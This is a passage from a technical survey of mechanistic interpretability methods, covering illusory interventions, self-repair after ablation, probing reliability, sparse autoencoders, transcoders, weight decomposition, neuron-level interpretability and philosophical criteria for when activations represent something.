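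Makelov and colleagues call a swap illusory if it works through a route that is inactive in normal runs. They concede that the copying network's units are only one way to describe its hidden layer, and that in a rotated description the mixed direction would take over the role of unit 3. They also concede that the MLP might contain two sets of directions whose effects normally cancel. They think this is unlikely because, by their argument, a direction like this should exist in almost any MLP between two communicating components, and it would be surprising if all of them took part in the task.

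Wu and colleagues are right that the mixed direction predicts the results of swaps made along it. But it gives the wrong account of how the network copies $x$ in a normal run, because unit 2 is always zero in such a run.

### Activations that no input produces

Units 1 and 3 always match in normal runs of the copying network, so no input produces (0, 1, −1). Swapping unit 3 gives (−1, 0, 1), which no input produces either, but this mismatch is harmless because the output ignores unit 1. A mismatch between the two units therefore can't fully explain the wrong answer.

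*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that interventions routinely push activations out of their usual range. Suppose the activations for one class fill a disc of radius $r$. If an analyst combines the horizontal coordinate of the disc's rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its highest point, the result lies $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre, outside the disc. Swapping coordinates can produce a point outside any shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes. The paper also tests three common methods on language models: shifting activations by a mean difference, replacing them with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and applying a variant of DAS. All three moved activations further from their usual distribution than ordinary sampling variation would.

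Whether this matters depends on what later layers do with the unusual activation. Grant and colleagues give a small example with activations $(a, b, c, d)$ and three units, each of which replaces negative values with zero:

$$u_1 = 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d - 0.5, \qquad u_2 = b - 0.5, \qquad u_3 = a + b - c - d.$$

The network answers "A" if the units sum to more than zero. Class A has the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Unit 3 is 1 in all four. Steering from B to A adds the mean difference, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

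- The activation (0, 0, 1, 0) becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The units are then 0, 0 and 0.5, so the answer is "A" only because of unit 3.
- The activation (0, 0, 1, 1) becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5). The units are then 0.25, 0 and 0, so the answer is "A" because of unit 1, which some normal class-A inputs also activate.

The output looks right in both cases, but the steering works through a normal route only in the second. The abnormal activity can also lead to a wrong answer in other contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third possible answer, "C", that depends on unit 3 and a context signal. The first steered input still gets the answer "A" when the signal is weak, but it gets "C" when the signal is 0.9, a value that would not produce "C" in a normal run.

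Adding a penalty to DAS training can keep interventions closer to the normal range. The penalty grows with the distance between the edited activation and the average of normal activations that have the intended values. On a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering the success rate of the swaps. On artificial data, training on the penalty alone reduced a measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, with success rates above 99 per cent either way. The directions learned this way also worked better on classes outside the training set.

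Grant and colleagues warn that less divergence does not rule out hidden pathways. An average of normal activations can also be abnormal for the network, as their four-number example shows. The average of the two class-A activations is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which sets all three units to zero, so the network would not answer "A".

### When an ablation seems to do nothing

The simplest reason for a false negative is redundancy. If two units both hold a positive number $x$ and the output is the larger of the two, deleting either unit leaves the output unchanged, but deleting both changes it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result in mice. When researchers briefly silenced a movement-planning area in one half of the brain, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced it in both halves, its activity did not recover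 before the mouse had to move.

In language models, ablating one component can also change what later components do. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts. They measured each layer's direct effect, which is how much its own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred token. They then replaced the layer's output with its output on another prompt and measured the total change in that logit.

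At most layers, deleting the layer lowered the token's logit by less than the layer's direct effect, even though later layers also lost its output. In some cases a later attention layer contributed more than before. In others, a later MLP that had been lowering the logit lowered it less. Together these changes offset about 70 per cent of the reduction in the middle layers. *Copy Suppression (2023)* reports the same kind of compensation in GPT-2 Small, where deleting three name-mover heads changed the direct effects of all the heads after them.

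In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) deleted single attention heads and measured how much the rest of the model compensated on ordinary text, an effect known as self-repair. If a head directly adds 0.5 to a logit and deleting the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head.

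Some self-repair comes from simple arithmetic. Before computing logits, a language model divides the final activation by a measure of its size, $S$. Deleting a head usually makes the activation smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, $S'$, and everything that remains counts for more. If nothing else changes, the change in the logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

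where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Deleting the head then changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so a 2 per cent change in scale hides more than a third of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as rough.

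This part of self-repair is a side effect of the ablation and does not show that the model has a backup. Other parts may have similar explanations, and the measurements come from models much smaller than today's best. Still, the measurements show that a small effect after an ablation is weak evidence that a component is unimportant. Because self-repair is usually incomplete, ablations can identify the most important components, but they may misclassify borderline ones.

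### Removing too little or too much

An ablation or swap also misleads if it changes the wrong information. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, assess this with two scores. Completeness measures how fully an intervention changes the target property, and selectivity measures how well it preserves other properties. (This is a different measure from Hewitt and Liang's selectivity.)

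Canby and colleagues calculate both scores from validation probes, which they train separately from the probes that guide the intervention. If an edit should change a noun from singular to plural and the validation probe then gives "plural" a probability of 80 per cent, completeness is 0.8. If the edit should remove the noun's number, the probe should give "singular" and "plural" 50 per cent each. If it still gives "singular" 90 per cent, completeness is 0.2.

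They tested six methods on BERT, using sentences in which the verb must agree with its subject although another noun is closer, as in "the boy with the keys". The target was the subject's grammatical number, and the property to preserve was the other noun's. The table gives each method's final-layer scores at its best setting. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, which is high only if both are.

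| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Linear switch of value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear switch of value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| PGD | Nonlinear switch of value | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear switch of value | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |

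Making an edit stronger generally increased completeness but eventually reduced selectivity. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability (2024)* notes that if behaviour changes after a powerful edit, the cause could be the target property or the collateral damage. The nonlinear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was in layers 10 to 12.

The low completeness of the removal methods may partly reflect a measurement problem. English has no sentence in which "boy" is neither singular nor plural, so the validation probes were never trained on an activation like the one a perfect removal would produce. High completeness can also mislead, because a probe can assign high probability to a value even when the activation is far outside the normal range. AlterRep's score of 1.00 shows that the probe predicts the new value, but not that the edited activation resembles one from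 a sentence with that value.

### Causal relevance and causal role

Even when an intervention changes only its target and the output changes in response, the result may not show what the target does. Hu and colleagues distinguish a component's causal relevance, which is whether changing it changes the behaviour, from its causal role, which is the operation it performs. In their example, temporarily silencing a brain region involved in zebra finch song disrupts singing immediately, but if researchers permanently destroy the region, singing is impaired at first and then recovers.

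If the region were essential for producing the song, permanent damage should be at least as harmful as temporary silencing. The likely explanation is that sudden silencing disturbs downstream circuits, which can adjust if they have time. The silencing experiment therefore shows that the region is causally relevant, but not that it produces the song.

Ablating a component of a trained network is more like temporarily silencing a brain region than permanently damaging it. Later layers receive an unfamiliar activation and cannot adjust to it because the weights stay fixed. To identify a component's role, Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation it might perform and predicting which later quantities should change and which should not.

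Suppose deleting an attention head makes GPT-2 choose the wrong name. The head might carry the order of the names, or it might only keep the residual stream at its usual scale. If it carries the order, swapping in its output from a sentence with the names reversed should redirect the name movers' attention without changing unrelated predictions. If it only maintains the scale, any typical output should work equally well, so the swap should have little effect.

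### Checks for each failure

| Possible failure | Check |
|---|---|
| A swap works through a dormant pathway | Swap the whole component, then only the readable part of the direction. Repeat the search with random weights. |
| The edited activation is out of range | Measure its distance from normal activations, look for units that only the intervention activates, and repeat the test in other contexts. |
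| Another component holds a copy | Ablate the suspected copies together. |
| Later components compensate | Compare direct and total effects, and hold the final rescaling fixed. |
| The edit removes too little or too much | Use separate validation probes for the target and for properties that should stay the same. |
| The component is relevant, but its role is unclear | Find an intervention for which the candidate roles predict different results. |

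Makelov and colleagues also recommend searching for directions in the residual stream instead of inside an MLP. All updates to a token pass through the residual stream, so no earlier component can bypass the swap.

The choice of replacement value also matters. When Rushing and Nanda set one attention head's output to zero, this triggered the rescaling effect on every token they checked, compared with 91 per cent when they replaced it with the head's output on other text. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) use average activations as the ablation baseline on the same GPT-2 task. Averaging keeps what the sentences have in common, such as their grammar, but removes information about which names appear and in what order.

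They also intervene on whole groups of attention heads that share a function, which makes it harder for one head to mask the loss of another. They describe the heads' outputs as sums of vectors for the two names and their order. The model could still do the task when they kept only these sums, and it did much worse when they kept only the remainder.

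## Features of the activations and features of the model

An intervention tests a component that someone has already proposed. Analysts who have no property in mind usually find candidate components by using an algorithm to split recorded activations into parts. Chughtai and Bushnaq argued in January 2025 that this will probably produce the wrong parts, because the algorithm fits the activations without accounting for what later layers do with them.

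They suggested defining the features of the activations as the parts that let us record a layer's activations in the fewest bits, and the features of the model as the ones that give the simplest causal graph. The second standard is the one that favoured the total $i+j+k$ in the three-unit network. Every feature is a node in this graph, with an edge to each later feature it helps compute, and a simple graph has few edges and separate modules for separate jobs. The two definitions can pick out different features in the same layer because the first describes data and the second describes a computation.

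The most common algorithm for splitting activations is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which Tiwari and colleagues used to take apart a truth probe. An SAE has a dictionary of directions $d_1, d_2, \dots$, each of length 1, and usually has many more of them than the activation has numbers. For each activation $h$ it computes one non-negative number $z_i$ per direction, called a latent, and adds up the directions in those amounts to get a reconstruction $\hat h = \sum_i z_i d_i$. Training reduces

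$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i,$$

which is the reconstruction error plus a penalty that keeps most latents at zero. Nothing in this formula refers to later layers. The SAE would learn the same dictionary if someone deleted the rest of the network.

### Where the two kinds of feature differ

Suppose a network adds two inputs, $x$ and $y$, and $y$ equals $x^2$ in every example in the dataset. An activation that holds both numbers then lies on a curve, so a single number $t$ specifies it. For example, $t = 2$ specifies (2, 4). The shortest description of the activations uses $t$, but the network uses $x$ and $y$. If an analyst changes (2, 4) to (2, 9), which is off the curve, the output goes from 6 to 11 because the network still adds the two numbers. Describing the network in terms of $t$ would imply that it computes $t + t^2$, but no part of it squares a number.

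Chughtai and Bushnaq expect the same in real networks, because training data contain far more statistical relationships than a finite network can learn to use. Curves occur in real activations. In *the world inside neural networks*, the interpretability company Goodfire lists loops for the days of the week and the months, and smooth curves for years. An SAE covers a curve with many short segments, each with its own latent. In another of Chughtai and Bushnaq's examples, an SAE finds 500 segments on a curve that the network handles with 100 directions. The network's division of the curve is coarse in most places and fine where later layers need precision.

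Their example of coloured shapes has red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles. Let one coordinate be 1 for red and −1 for blue, and another be 1 for a square and −1 for a circle, so that a red square is (1, 1). An SAE with four latents can reconstruct every object perfectly in two ways. If the latents represent red, blue, square and circle, each object activates two latents at a value of 1, and the penalty is $2\lambda$. If each latent represents a combination of colour and shape, each object activates only one, at $\sqrt 2$, and the penalty is about $1.41\lambda$. Training therefore favours the compound features, whatever the later layers do.

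The simplest graph depends on those later layers. The table gives the number of edges from each set of four features to the units that respond to them.

| Later units respond to | Edges from compound features | Edges from red, blue, square and circle |
|---|---|---|
| Colour alone (one unit), shape alone (one unit) | 8 | 4 |
| Each combination (four units) | 4 | 8 |

SAEs don't always find compounds. If three colours and three shapes were present at once, representing the pairs would take nine active latents and representing the separate properties only six, so an SAE would learn the separate properties. Chughtai and Bushnaq point out that this wouldn't establish that the network uses the separate properties. It might use the compounds because they suit a later computation.

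In their last example, a layer of ten units computes $x^2$. In one construction, unit $j$, for $j$ from 0 to 9, holds $x - j$ when that is positive and 0 otherwise. Unit 0 has an output weight of 1, and each of the others has a weight of 2. For $x = 3$, the units hold 3, 2, 1 and then zeros, so the output is $3 + 2 \cdot 2 + 2 \cdot 1 = 9$. The output is exactly $x^2$ for whole numbers from 0 to 10, and at most 0.25 too high in between.

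The output depends on only one direction in this ten-dimensional space, (1, 2, 2, …, 2), but the activations also vary in the nine dimensions perpendicular to it. The activations alone don't show which direction affects the output. For example, if $x$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 10, the direction of greatest variance has its largest weight on unit 0 and its smallest on unit 9, whereas the output gives unit 9 twice the weight of unit 0.

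With only ten units, an analyst can solve the problem by looking at the output weights. This is much harder in a layer of 40,000 units that computes 80,000 such functions, using ten units for each and sharing units between functions that are rarely needed together. An SAE might then find many directions that look meaningful because each relates to one function, but few that the next layer uses.

### Objections to the distinction

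Several researchers replied that interventions can distinguish the two kinds of feature. Interventions do eliminate some candidates. For example, moving an activation of the squaring layer at right angles to (1, 2, 2, …, 2) leaves the output unchanged. Chughtai and Bushnaq's side accepted that interventions give some evidence about causation, but asked how an analyst would know the ideal result, and how the test would distinguish a true feature from one close to it. If a candidate direction has a cosine of 0.9 with the direction the output depends on, a push along it has 90 per cent of the full effect. An analyst who doesn't know how large the full effect should be won't notice the difference. Compound features also pass the test, because swapping "red square" for "blue square" changes the colour unit's input exactly as changing red to blue would.

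Other respondents accepted that an SAE may divide things up differently from the network, but denied that this matters much. They argued that it is useful to know that a layer represents red squares, and that we can work out from later layers how the network treats redness in general. The answer was that the same defence applies to the raw units. They describe the activations perfectly, which SAEs never quite do, and every feature is some combination of them. A decomposition is meant to find out from the later computation which combinations matter, so an analyst who still has to do this after using an SAE has conceded that the difference is important.

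This answer somewhat understates the value of SAEs, since a person can learn more from a list of recognisable concepts than from 4,096 raw numbers. But the choice of vocabulary matters for cases missing from the analyst's data. Suppose the data contain no red circles. An SAE with compound latents for the other three objects cannot reconstruct the red circle's activation, (1, −1), because no non-negative combination of their directions produces it. A description in terms of colour and shape already covers the red circle, and predicts that the colour unit will respond to it as it does to a red square.

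### Sparse autoencoders on untrained networks

If much of what SAEs find comes from the structure of the input, they should find interpretable features even in networks that have learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the original models and on randomised versions of them. Some versions had new random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones, and one had the weights from before training. As a control, they also fed the trained models a fresh random vector in place of each token, so that the activations had no consistent relation to the text.

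To score a latent, a language model first described it from passages on which it was active. The language model then used the description to judge whether marks on other passages picked out the tokens that activated the latent. For Pythia-6.9B, the scores for trained and randomised models overlapped, while the control scored near chance. But in the smallest models the randomised versions scored lower, and an earlier study of one-layer transformers also found a clear gap between trained and randomised models.

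A random network can do well on this test because it passes on information about its input. Heap and colleagues found that latents from randomised models tended to respond to one token or a few, at every layer. In the trained models, latents responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features. The usual scores did not reflect this difference because they measure whether someone can describe what activates a latent, and a latent that responds only to the word "the" is easy to describe.

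Heap and colleagues conclude that such scores are useful but insufficient, and recommend comparing SAEs with a randomised baseline, as earlier researchers did with probes. The result may also apply only to language, where individual words and concepts are rare enough to suit a sparse dictionary. Heap and colleagues cite a study of chess in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones.

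### Transcoders and gradients

Chughtai and Bushnaq recommended giving decomposition methods more information about the computation. A transcoder does this for one of a transformer's MLPs. It has the same form as an SAE, but it learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input rather than reproduce its own input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) proposed it for tracing how features affect one another. An SAE feature usually involves many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, so a trace through the MLP quickly becomes unmanageable. Each transcoder latent reads one direction and writes another, so the trace can cross the MLP in a single step.

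*Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares transcoders and SAEs on a network with known components. The network activates a fixed number of MLP neurons at a time, so the MLP's output is a sum of known vectors that an analyst can compare with the recovered features. Transcoders reconstructed the output 3.8 times more accurately than SAEs, and their features had a 53 per cent higher cosine similarity to the true neurons.

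Transcoders can still pick up structure that the network does not use. One reply to Chughtai and Bushnaq gave the hypothetical example of data on a curve in a plane and an MLP that only rotates the plane. A transcoder would match short segments of the curve before the rotation with short segments after it, although the MLP applies the same rotation to every point in the plane. Chughtai and Bushnaq agreed that the basic versions of the method have this problem.

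Gradients provide information about what happens downstream. The gradient $g$ is the rate at which the output changes as each unit changes, so a latent's estimated effect on the output is $z_i\,(g \cdot d_i)$. In the squaring layer, $g$ is (1, 2, 2, …, 2) on every input, so, as one reader of the post pointed out, gradients give the right direction immediately. A dictionary trained to keep these effects sparse, as well as the latents, should ignore variation that never reaches the output. In early 2025, researchers discussing the post reported that such penalties were brittle in training and that they knew of nobody who had tried these dictionaries on larger models.

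### Decomposing the weights

Activations depend on the dataset, whereas the weights stay the same and determine everything the network does. Several researchers, including Bushnaq, have therefore tried to divide up the weights themselves. In the current method, each weight matrix $W$ is a sum of simple components,

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top},$$

where each component computes $v_c \cdot x$ from its input $x$ and writes that multiple of the direction $u_c$. There can be more components than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can represent functions that share units.

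In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) set four requirements for the components of a network's weights. The components must add up to the weights. As few as possible should matter on any one input, and any selection that includes those few must be enough to produce the network's output on that input. Each component should be as simple as possible.

We can apply these requirements to the three-unit network that adds $i$, $j$ and $k$. The weights into the idle units 1 and 3 never matter, which leaves one component that reads $i+j+k$ and writes it to unit 2. We could split it into a component that reads $i+j$ and one that reads $k$, and the two would still add up to the right weights. But with all thousand inputs equally likely, each input would then use 1.89 components on average, compared with 0.999 without the split. We can therefore use the requirement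 of few components to choose the total over $i+j$, which we could not do with the interchange interventions.

The methods differ mainly in how they decide which components matter. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) estimates this from gradients, but acknowledges that such estimates are not always accurate. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) instead removes random amounts of the components judged unnecessary during training. Bushnaq and colleagues search for the removals that do the most damage, which guards against cancellation. If one component adds 5 to a unit and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone changes the unit by 5.

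Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The method needed fewer active components than transcoders for the same accuracy. Its components were about as easy to interpret and less prone to splitting, in which one feature breaks up into several narrower ones as the dictionary grows. The method also decomposed attention layers, where many components spanned several heads. One pair of components, for instance, detected "it" with a linking verb. As a proof of concept, they manually rewrote the weights involved in predicting emotions, and the model's behaviour changed predictably.

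A manual edit tests more than whether the components fit, since it uses the explanation to predict how a new network will behave. But the model is tiny by current standards, and it is unknown whether the method works on models as large as those in commercial use. The method also still depends partly on the data, because it requires that few components matter for the inputs in some dataset.

### The case for individual neurons

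Neurons are natural candidates for features of the model because they are components of the network itself, and an MLP's nonlinear function acts on each one separately. An analyst who describes the layer by mixtures of neurons has to undo the mixing before applying the function. Researchers turned to SAEs because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons by relying on few concepts being active at once.

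Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who had helped establish this view, disputed it in October 2026 in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. A famous example of polysemanticity was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects pointed, V-like shapes. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

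The essay, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *I Can See Everything*, attributes most apparent mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron branches out from one concept to related ones. For example, one language neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". A preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90 per cent had one main function, about 7 per cent had two related ones, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained.

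In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI had interpreted only 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times reports a new estimate of about 70 per cent, from a random sample of 500. Mowshowitz notes that the figures of 1.7 and 90 per cent are not directly comparable. They come from different models, and the 2023 count included only neurons for which a short description captured more than half of the variation in activity.

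Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose and thinks several of its examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Cammarata writes that polysemanticity is "often more a claim about the observer than the neuron". Saying that a neuron has a single meaning could also be more a claim about the observer, because a determined person can find a theme in almost any set of examples. A label is more convincing if it predicts how the neuron responds to inputs that nobody used to choose the label.

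In November 2026, Anthropic researchers reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron could still contribute different concepts on different inputs. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) looks for groups of neurons behind recurring behaviours. It cites earlier work in which small sets of neurons carried out steps in arithmetic, such as detecting the range a number falls in.

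Labels describe what activates a neuron. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) also measured what neurons contribute to the output. They kept only the most active neurons in each MLP, roughly 50 at a time, and trained a linear correction to compensate for the neurons they removed. This changed the model's predictions less than replacing the MLPs with transcoders did, even though the transcoders reconstructed the MLPs' outputs more accurately. Some of what a transcoder captures therefore makes little difference to the model's behaviour, as one would expect from Chughtai and Bushnaq's argument.

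They also found that many transcoder features are close copies of individual neurons, reading and writing nearly the same directions. Across 13 published transcoders, such features made up a large share of activity in late layers, often more than half, but were much rarer in early layers.

Neurons do worse on narrow concepts. For two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase 76 per cent of the time, and the best neuron almost never did. At weaker activations, neurons also respond to several distinct kinds of text. *Sparse Transformer* reports that when an ordinary, dense MLP was trained to imitate a sparse one, each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse MLP's neurons. A network can evidently do the same job with neurons that are much harder to interpret, even if ordinary training produces fewer such neurons than people thought.

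### Whether one decomposition is correct

If a network has a single correct set of features, different runs of a good method should find it. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders from different random starting points and looked for features that recurred. In transcoders with 32,000 features, about 94 per cent of the neuron-like features had a close match in another run, compared with about 9 per cent of the others. They conclude that only the neuron-like features correspond stably to something in the MLP.

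That conclusion is less secure for larger transcoders. In a transcoder with a million features, about 22,000 recurred, and slightly more than half of these were not neuron-like. Recurrence is also only indirect evidence. An SAE trained on the three-unit network might find the idle unit every time, and Chughtai and Bushnaq observe that SAE features vary with the training data as well as with the starting point.

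Their own standard, the simplest causal graph, doesn't always determine which features to choose. Suppose a network contains all six of the later units in the coloured-shapes table: one for colour, one for shape and four for the combinations. With the compound features, the colour and shape units need 8 edges and the combination units need 4. With the separate properties, they need 4 and 8, so the total is 12 either way. An analyst could also keep all eight features and connect each unit to whichever kind needs fewer edges. That takes only 8 edges but twice as many nodes, so the simplest graph depends on how nodes are weighted against edges, which nothing in the network determines.

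Bushnaq and colleagues also leave the question open. They call components that meet their requirements strong candidates for a network's "ground truth" mechanisms, but add in a footnote that this assumes such mechanisms exist in networks larger than toy models. Several incompatible algorithms fitted even the small exclusive-or network from the first section.

Some descriptions tie, but that does not make all descriptions equally good. Adding an idle unit, or a curve that later layers ignore, would not improve the graph by any count of nodes and edges. When two descriptions tie, as with the six units, an analyst can use either, provided it also predicts what the network does with a red circle that was not in the data.

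## When a state represents something for the system itself

An analyst can choose between descriptions of a network by counting nodes and edges. Philosophers of mind have instead looked for a standard inside the system, asking whether another part of the system receives a state and acts on the information that state carries.

Tree rings carry information about past weather that the tree itself doesn't use. A tree adds a ring each year, usually a narrow one in a drought, so a scientist with a core from the trunk can tell which years were dry. Narrow rings may affect how well the wood supports the tree and carries water, but no part of the tree responds to the widths as a record of past weather. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, makes a similar point about a map of Toronto. Someone who can only soak up spilled milk with the map can't use what it shows about the streets.

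### What a user of information contributes

Fred Dretske, Ruth Millikan and Nicholas Shea each give the user of information a different role in representation. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske argues that the user turns information into representation. Suppose a state in a bird's brain occurs when a bitter kind of butterfly is nearby, and the bird learns to avoid those butterflies. The state now helps control the bird's behavior because of the information it carries. Carrying that information becomes the state's function, so the state can fail to perform it, for example when a harmless look-alike triggers the state.

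In Millikan's account, a signal's content is whatever has to be true for its consumer's response to do its job. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive. Diving helps them only if there is danger, so the splash means danger, even if most splashes are false alarms. The same applies inside an organism, where one part produces a signal and another consumes it. A decoder fitted to splashes might predict nervous beavers better than it predicts danger, but that wouldn't change what the splash means.

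Shea proposes in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) that a component represents a property if it carries information about the property and this information helps explain how the system succeeds at a task. The task must be a robust behaviour that natural selection or learning has stabilised.

On all three accounts, the idle unit in the three-unit network represents nothing for the network, because nothing later responds to it.

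### Three criteria and the experiments that test them

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), turned what such accounts have in common into tests for language models. The activations at some point in a model represent a property if they meet three criteria:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the model uses this information to perform its task.
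- **Misrepresentation:** it is possible, at least in principle, for an activation to misrepresent the property.

Harding treats the criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as a complete definition. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, BERT has been trained further to judge whether sentences are grammatical. It wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. To evaluate this explanation, we need to know what it would mean for BERT to represent a word's part of speech, and to represent it incorrectly.

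A successful probe is enough for the information criterion, and BERT meets it for part of speech.

The use criterion requires an ablation. Let $g$ be a probe that returns a probability for each part of speech, $H$ the entropy of those probabilities, and $a(h)$ the activation after the ablation. The probe has to become less certain:

$$H\big(g(a(h))\big) > H\big(g(h)\big).$$

The edit must confuse every successful probe that plausibly reads the property the way later layers do. We don't know how those layers read it, so an edit that confuses only one probe might leave the information they use intact. An analyst can train several probes and check that the edit confuses them all. Probes for other properties should give nearly the same predictions as before the edit, because otherwise the edit might have changed the output through one of those properties.

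Removing the feature then has to make the output worse in the expected way. Suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If it uses the subject's grammatical number, removing that information should move both probabilities towards 50 per cent. A change to 99 per cent for "was" and 1 per cent for "were" might also lower the model's score, but it wouldn't be evidence that the model had been using number.

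The erasure experiments on BERT come close to this test. With LEACE, removing part-of-speech information did more damage than removing random directions, and with INLP, many of BERT's errors were words of the wrong part of speech. But comparing with random directions only partly replaces checking the effect on other properties. Harding adds that INLP does more than the criterion requires, since any reduction in the probes' certainty would satisfy it.

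To test for misrepresentation, the analyst makes the opposite edit and corrects BERT's activation for "waltzes" so that all the plausible probes give "noun" a higher probability, again without affecting the probes for other properties. If BERT then rates the sentence as more likely to be grammatical, the original activation misrepresented the word. If the rating doesn't change, the researcher's explanation is probably wrong, at least for that part of BERT. Harding describes this experiment but did not run it.

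An interchange with another sentence can't settle the matter on its own, because it counts as a correction only if we already know that the other activation was right. Harding suggests searching for the edited activation $h'$ in small steps, as in the first Othello experiment, but with extra terms that protect other properties:

$$\mathcal{L}(h') = \ell\big(p,\, g(h')\big) + \sum_Y \lambda_Y\, \ell\big(g_Y(h),\, g_Y(h')\big).$$

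Here $p$ is the correct label, and $\ell$ measures how far a probe's prediction is from its target. The first term pulls the part-of-speech probe's prediction towards "noun". Each later term penalises any change in the prediction of a probe $g_Y$ for another property $Y$, with a weight $\lambda_Y$ that the analyst picks.

Two properties may be too closely linked for any edit to change one without the other. Harding accepts that in such cases there may be no fact about which of the two the activations represent.

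### Tasks and mistakes

Harding's criteria apply to one task at a time. The erasure experiments tested whether BERT uses part of speech to predict words, so they don't establish that it uses part of speech to judge grammar.

Yetman thinks this makes representation too narrow. A map of Toronto helps explain how its owner gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, but also how they get between any other two points in the city. If the map represented the streets only relative to one trip, we would need a new explanation for each trip. Yetman gives four conditions that are together sufficient for representation. A state must carry information about a feature, and the system must be able to exploit that information. Exploiting it must enable robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state must play a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. The last condition excludes irrelevant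 information, such as what the map indicates about which ink its printer had in stock, because nothing its owner does with the map relates to ink.

The two accounts differ less in experiments than in theory, because every test of use needs some task, so evidence comes one task at a time on either account. But Yetman's account makes a riskier prediction. If BERT represents part of speech in this general sense, disturbing that representation should affect a range of tasks for which part of speech matters, so an analyst who has tested only word prediction still needs to test others.

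The other disagreement is about mistakes. Harding, like Shea, wants representation to explain failures as well as successes. Yetman replies that a system can fail with an accurate representation and succeed with an inaccurate one. Someone who always holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while a map that gets only the highways right works perfectly for a driver who stays on them.

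These examples count against a simple link between accuracy and success, but not against Harding's criterion, which requires only that misrepresentation be possible. The highway map easily meets this criterion because most of what it shows is wrong. The examples do affect how to interpret the experiment, because correcting an activation might not improve a model's output if the model doesn't need the property on that input or uses it badly. Similarly, correcting a side street on the map wouldn't help the driver. An edit that makes no difference is therefore weak evidence that the activation was right.

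Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, object for a different reason. They propose four standards for deciding when a language model has something like beliefs. The candidate states should be mostly accurate where we expect the model to have learned the answer, consistent with one another, and in the same format across subjects, and the model should use them. They consider a separate misrepresentation criterion redundant for this purpose, because a model that marks statements as true or false and uses the marks can mark a statement wrongly, and testing use already includes switching the marks.

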